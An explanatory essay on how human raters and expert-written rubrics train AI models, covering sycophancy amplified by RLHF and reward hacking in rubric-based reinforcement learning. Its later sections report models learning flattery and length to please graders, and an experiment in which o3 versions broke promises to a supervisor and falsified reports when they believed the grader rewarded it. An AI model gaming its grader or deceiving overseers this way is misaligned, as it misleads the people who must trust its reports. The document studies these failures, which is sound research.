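- **Extension.** Raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. The company should choose people who reproduce its decisions, and can overrule them whenever it disagrees.
- **Evidence.** Raters supply information the designers lack, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Questions of fact call for expertise, while questions about a community call for a representative sample.
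- **Authority.** Raters help decide how the system should behave because they represent the public. The company then has a reason to accept their decision even if it thinks they are wrong.

Mint and the Air Galoshes guide's rule against personal judgement are both clear cases of extension. Coyne considers extension reasonable for matters of style, where no answer is objectively right and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. Extension also keeps the responsibility with the company. If Google said its model avoids preaching because that is what people prefer, it would be attributing its own decision to the raters.

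Raters in NVIDIA's projects served as both extension and evidence. The company set the order of priorities, but raters searched the internet to check facts, and the 2025 project required relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for coding. Coyne warns that the two roles usually conflict, but allows an exception that applies here, when a designer wants raters to find out what is true. High agreement is a sensible goal for fact-checking because the raters are all looking for the same facts.

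Discarding pairs on which raters disagree makes less sense for matters of taste. NVIDIA invited raters to use personal preference when two answers differed only slightly, then left the pair out of training if their preferences cancelled out. This removes real differences between people along with careless mistakes. Someone studying what a community prefers would keep the disagreement as a finding.

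None of these projects gives raters authority in Coyne's sense. NVIDIA's 2025 raters came from 77 countries and regions, but 57% of those working on general questions were in the United States and 17% in Britain. Nobody selected the raters to represent the public.

### Whether raters have a preference at all

All three roles depend on ratings expressing judgements that the raters would stand by. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that small changes in wording can alter their answers. A rating scale without a tie option similarly encourages raters to choose one response even when they have no preference.

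In PRISM and PluriHarms, two research datasets with no known link to Outlier, raters sometimes scored identical or equivalent text inconsistently. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems the maximum harm score of 100, but scored a reworded version 0. In 16.7% of comparisons between prompts with equivalent meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points.

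The less consistent raters scored prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so their errors did not cancel out. Removing these raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Safety labels can therefore depend a lot on which raters are kept. The new labels may not be better, because consistent raters could simply be stricter, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. The test of wording also used only seven pairs of prompts.

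The criticism applies to some ratings in work like NVIDIA's more than others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have real preferences when one answer is clearly better, such as when only one follows the instructions. Slight preferences and judgements of tone are more doubtful. Kappa can't show whether a preference is real, because it measures agreement between different raters, not whether the same person would give the same rating again.

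### Do ratings teach flattery?

Chatbots sometimes agree with users who are wrong, a fault researchers call sycophancy. One common explanation is that raters like answers that agree with the user, and that reinforcement learning exaggerates this preference.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when that would happen. Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim with probability *p* before reinforcement learning. Under the RLHF objective given earlier, with its penalty strength β, the probability changes by

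$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here *m₁* is the average of e^(r/β) over the answers that agree with the user, *m₀* is the same average over those that don't, and *Z* is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when *m₁* is larger than *m₀*.

A small bias among raters can make a model much more likely to agree with a false claim. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss turns this into a score gap of about 0.2. If the model agreed with the false claim 30% of the time before training, the ideal solution raises that to 39% with β at 0.5, and to 76% with β at 0.1. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would reach just 7% even at the lower β, so training does the most damage where the model was already unsure.

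The best recent evidence on whether raters have this bias comes from a Meta paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to grade how far answers in three human preference datasets validated the user's claims. The share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more validating exceeded the share in which it was less validating by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries.

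Much of that preference was harmless, because the user was right. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and -2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters compare answers to their own prompts, which may make them favor agreement more. The study is evidence against the idea that raters generally reward flattery, but a small average preference may still matter, because Shapira and colleagues' result indicates that training can amplify it. Flattery also has causes other than ratings. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points across 14 models.

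NVIDIA's 2024 guidelines told raters to prefer an answer that challenges a false premise. A language model classified the raters' written reasons, and only 1.4% mentioned factors linked to sycophancy, such as agreement with the user. That is encouraging, although raters may not notice, or admit, that agreement swayed them. An Outlier contractor rating a stranger's chat has less reason than the stranger to enjoy the agreement, but no published study has measured this on Outlier.

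### Where no answer can be checked

For mathematics and much programming, developers can and should avoid these problems by checking the result automatically. A reward model trained only on NVIDIA's 2025 coding ratings did poorly at identifying correct code, scoring 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, where guessing would give about 50%. The raters had also considered comments and coding style, which matter to a programmer maintaining the code but don't determine whether it runs.

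No program can check whether a story is engaging or a condolence letter sounds sincere. A developer can use a model as the grader, but someone still has to decide what it should reward, and the obvious way to test whether it does so is to compare its grades with people's judgements. Raters' preferences, though, are likely to be least stable on such questions. Showing some raters the same pair again a few weeks later would reveal how often they change their minds. Ghafouri and colleagues think even a small set of repeated items would help, and it would cost much less than rating everything twice.

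## Expert problems and grading rubrics

Outlier lists "Write a Challenging Prompt" first among the tasks it describes to applicants, before rubrics and ratings. These prompts are hard problems with known answers that a program can check. How much a model learns from a problem depends on how often the model already solves it.

### How hard a problem should be

Some reinforcement learning methods have the model attempt each problem several times and compare the attempts with one another. A common one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If attempt *i* earns the reward *r_i*, its advantage is

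$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of the model's eight attempts are correct, and a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58.

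| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | -0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | -0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | -1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | -2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

When all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem half the time will almost always produce a mix of successes and failures. The chance of a mix is 57% if the model solves the problem 10% of the time, and 8% if it solves it 1% of the time. The most useful problems are therefore ones that the current model sometimes solves.

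Outlier describes the task as writing a question the model gets wrong, which is only half of this requirement. One wrong attempt is also weak evidence of difficulty, since a model that solves a problem nine times out of ten will still fail one first attempt in ten. A developer can measure difficulty by running the model on each submitted problem many times. The developer can save problems the model never solves for a stronger model or put them in a test set.

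Choosing questions that a model gets wrong concentrates the experts' own mistakes. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and give the wrong answer to 50 of them, and the model fails 20% of the other 950. The project then accepts 190 hard questions with correct answers, plus nearly all of the 50 with wrong answers, because the model is marked wrong on those even when it answers correctly. About a fifth of the accepted questions are faulty, although the experts were wrong only 5% of the time. A second expert who solves each problem without seeing the first answer can catch most of these errors, but traded accounts make it harder to guarantee that the second person is an expert.

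A faulty answer does the most harm in training when the model sometimes makes the same mistake as the expert, because the attempts that repeat the mistake get the large positive advantage. If none of the eight attempts matches the faulty answer, they all score zero and the problem does not change the model.

In some fields, experts must also be running short of questions that a model fails. On the leaderboards of Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, the best model scores 99.4 out of 100 on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of work on public software projects. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance jobs, is 21.25. A programmer looking for tasks that a model fails is more likely to find them in whole projects than in single bugs.

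### From a right answer to a list of criteria

Many questions that people take to a lawyer or a doctor have no single correct answer for a program to match. For these, the expert writes a rubric, and a model grader marks each of its weighted criteria as met or not. The reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *w_j* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c_j* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. In a hypothetical example, someone asks what to do after missing a dose of a medicine. The expert gives a weight of 5 to warning against a double dose, 3 to asking which medicine it is, and 2 to explaining when to call a doctor. An answer that meets the first and third criteria scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

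A rubric can grade any number of future answers to its prompt, whereas a preference rating covers only two particular answers. Anyone can read a rubric to see what it rewards. It also gives partial credit, so the model can learn from a group of attempts even if none is perfect.

GRPO can turn small differences in that partial credit into large differences in advantage, because its formula divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Four answers scoring 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 get advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and -1.41, and so do four answers scoring 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49. When answers are nearly equal, a grader's mistake on one minor criterion can decide which of them training reinforces.

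### A training study: Rubrics as Rewards

Scale AI tested this method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The company trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and separately on about 20,000 science prompts. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

OpenAI models wrote the main rubrics, rather than Outlier's experts. GPT-4o wrote the medical ones and o3-mini the science ones, each working from a reference answer to the prompt. In the most successful version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer one overall score instead of adding up separate marks. In relative terms, training on that score raised results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and by 7% on the multiple-choice science test GPQA-Diamond, compared with training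 on a grader's score from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

A smaller experiment compared rubrics by people with rubrics by models. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers (SFT) | 20.4% |
| A grader's overall score, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| A grader's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
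| A rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric by doctors | 34.8% |
| A rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The doctors' rubrics did about as well as those a model wrote from a reference answer. Without the reference answer, the model's rubrics did 3.9 points worse. Expert knowledge was therefore still useful, but an expert could supply it by writing one good answer, from which a model then derived the criteria. That would take less of the expert's time than writing and weighting 15 criteria. The same kind of answer was much less useful as a demonstration for a model to imitate.

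The weights made little difference either. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional gave a score of 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics. Keeping only the essential criteria gave 34.9%. Models had written all of these rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that anticipating a model's typical errors takes human experience, so an expert's weights and warnings might help more.

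HealthBench grades with rubrics, which may favour models trained on rubrics, and in the main experiments GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is reassuring because that test has fixed answers, but it was much smaller. Qwen2.5-7B is also far weaker than the models of late 2026. Later work supports using expert problems and rubrics together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a study in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

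### A test set: PRBench

Experts wrote the rubrics for *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning published for Scale AI. It has 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria by 182 professionals. The lawyers held law degrees, and the finance specialists had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. All of them passed a CV check and a qualification test. Scale AI calls them "domain experts" in its announcement and doesn't mention Outlier, so it is unclear whether it recruited them through the platform, but the work closely matches the rubric task that Outlier advertises.

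Each expert wrote a question from their own practice, sometimes after several turns of conversation with a model, and then wrote 10 to 30 criteria for grading the final answer. Every criterion had to be answerable as true or false, cover one point and contain all the information a grader needs. The expert chose one of six levels for it, from "Critically Important" to "Critically Detrimental", and then a weight between -10 and 10. For example, stating the formula for the liquidity ratio is worth 10 points in a question about keeping a bank's cash reserves above the legal minimum during a market shock. Negative weights penalise faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

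A second expert reviewed each task. Other experts then judged whether the criteria were accurate, relevant and well made, and agreed with 93.9% of them. If the rest are spread evenly, a typical task with 16 or 17 criteria contains one that another professional would reject. These experts assessed only the existing criteria and did not write their own, so their agreement does not show whether the list was complete.

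Experts agreed less on whether an answer met a criterion. Two of them graded GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.589. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the experts slightly more than they agreed with each other, at 0.603, so Akyürek and colleagues chose this cheap model as the grader. The experts' disagreement shows that even true-or-false criteria leave room for judgement.

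The best scores in 2025 were 51 out of 100 in finance and 50 in law, both by GPT-5 models. By late 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 led both Scale Labs rankings with about 60 and 61. In law, the much older GPT-5 Pro, at 50, still scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra at 43 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 49. It seems more likely that the newer models' answers leave out points on the experts' lists, or that some developers have trained on similar rubrics, than that newer models have become worse at legal advice. Length alone doesn't explain such differences, since some models in the 2025 results wrote answers nearly twice as long as those of the best models and still scored lower. Because Meta owns part of Scale, it would be valuable for an independent tester to repeat the comparison with new tasks.

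### Learning to please the grader

Akyürek and colleagues checked o4-mini's grading on answers from models that, as far as anyone knows, had not been trained with it as the grader. Reinforcement learning is a much harder test of a grader, because any mistake in a model's favour is rewarded and becomes more common. This is the main objection to rubric training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and unnecessary length among the tricks that models learn.

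A more accurate grader helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two graders with the majority vote of a panel of reference graders. GPT-4o-mini, the grader used in *Rubrics as Rewards*, agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time, while the stronger GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time. The model trained with the weaker grader stopped improving after 200 steps, while the one trained with the stronger grader kept improving until the end of training. But even with the stronger grader, the panel rejected a noticeable share of the criteria that the grader newly marked as met.

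*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a stock answer aimed at particular criteria scores well less reliably. Other work tries to correct the graders. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 7,000 judgements by professionals on whether an answer meets a criterion, and used them to build model graders that favour their own answers less. The experts supply the standard for checking the grader, which becomes more important as models do more of the grading.

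A deeper worry is that a model may come to pursue good grades for their own sake, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards good work, a model that pursues grades behaves identically to one that aims to do the task well. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing a model's beliefs about its grader.

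*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes an experiment in which two copies of the same model were fine-tuned on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. A version from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

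This is strong evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it predicted the grader would reward. The evidence that reinforcement learning caused the change is weaker, since it comes from a single training run. The o3 versions also had no safety training, and the tasks were mostly short programming problems with no expert rubrics.

In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter suggested that good safety training might counteract the tendency, but pointed out that gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that had safety training, leaned towards the grader too. The commenter also quoted Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which found that suppressing the model's internal signs of expecting a grader had "primarily superficial" effects, mainly changes in style and presentation, with no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour.

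Anthropic's result is reassuring, but it doesn't contradict the o3 experiment. Anthropic made a model think less about being graded, while Højmark and colleagues changed what a model thought the grader wanted. A model could behave well out of habit when it isn't thinking about a grader and still break a promise when it expects a reward for it.

Better rubrics solve only part of this problem. An expert can close a loophole by adding a criterion, but a model that seeks high grades will meet the new criterion too, and its score won't show why. Finding out requires tests where the grader favors a different response from the one the developer wants, and Outlier's description of the rubric task doesn't mention any such tests.

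### What people still add

If models can write rubrics and grade with them, developers might need far fewer people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from a Chinese project, seems at first to support this. The project trained reward models on 26 million pairs of answers, most of which no person on the project had checked. Its main model has only 8 billion parameters, yet it scored 92.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 82.4% for NVIDIA's model trained on the HelpSteer3 ratings.

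In the project's own comparison of methods, filtering extra data by people still raised the average score the most, by 2.3 points. Filtering with language models alone raised it by 0.1 points, which may be chance. Showing the models similar examples that people had already labelled added 0.9. The study shows that a modest number of careful human labels can make a very large amount of automatic labelling useful, but not that guided models label better than people do.

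The study also found that the people improved the reward model more when they had more help. The gain was 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 points when they also had a language model's notes on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 points when they also followed a strict procedure and could use search engines and other models. A contractor working quickly from a short guideline is closer to the first case, which suggests that some clients would gain more from better tools and more time per item than from more contractors.

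Outlier still advertises for experts in cardiology, dermatology, mathematics and personal finance, but these advertisements are weak evidence that models can't do the work. A lab may want specialists mainly for test sets, where independence from the model matters most. Scale's cuts to the team that serves AI labs also suggest that demand isn't growing everywhere.

### Training from written principles

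Teaching a model the reasons behind the rules can also reduce the number of examples it needs. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on older Claude models at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

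That last result matters for projects built on examples, like Air Galoshes, because more examples of a known failure may correct that failure and little else. If explanations carry over better to new situations, they can replace some of the case-by-case work of applying a company's policy, which Coyne calls extension, but the company then has to write the reasons for its rules as well as the rules.

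OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. It said that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and that it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter. If this works, ratings of tone, like those in Google's Project Mint, are an obvious candidate for replacement. But the announcement only describes plans, and is not evidence that OpenAI has stopped buying such ratings.

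Neither company's work shows that principles can replace expert knowledge. A model can explain why it should be honest with a patient and still recommend the wrong dose, and in *Rubrics as Rewards* a model needed a reference answer to write the best criteria. Developers who train on principles also still need tests that the training did not influence. Kutasov and colleagues could tell that training on test-like cases had failed to generalise only because they had separate audits for comparison.
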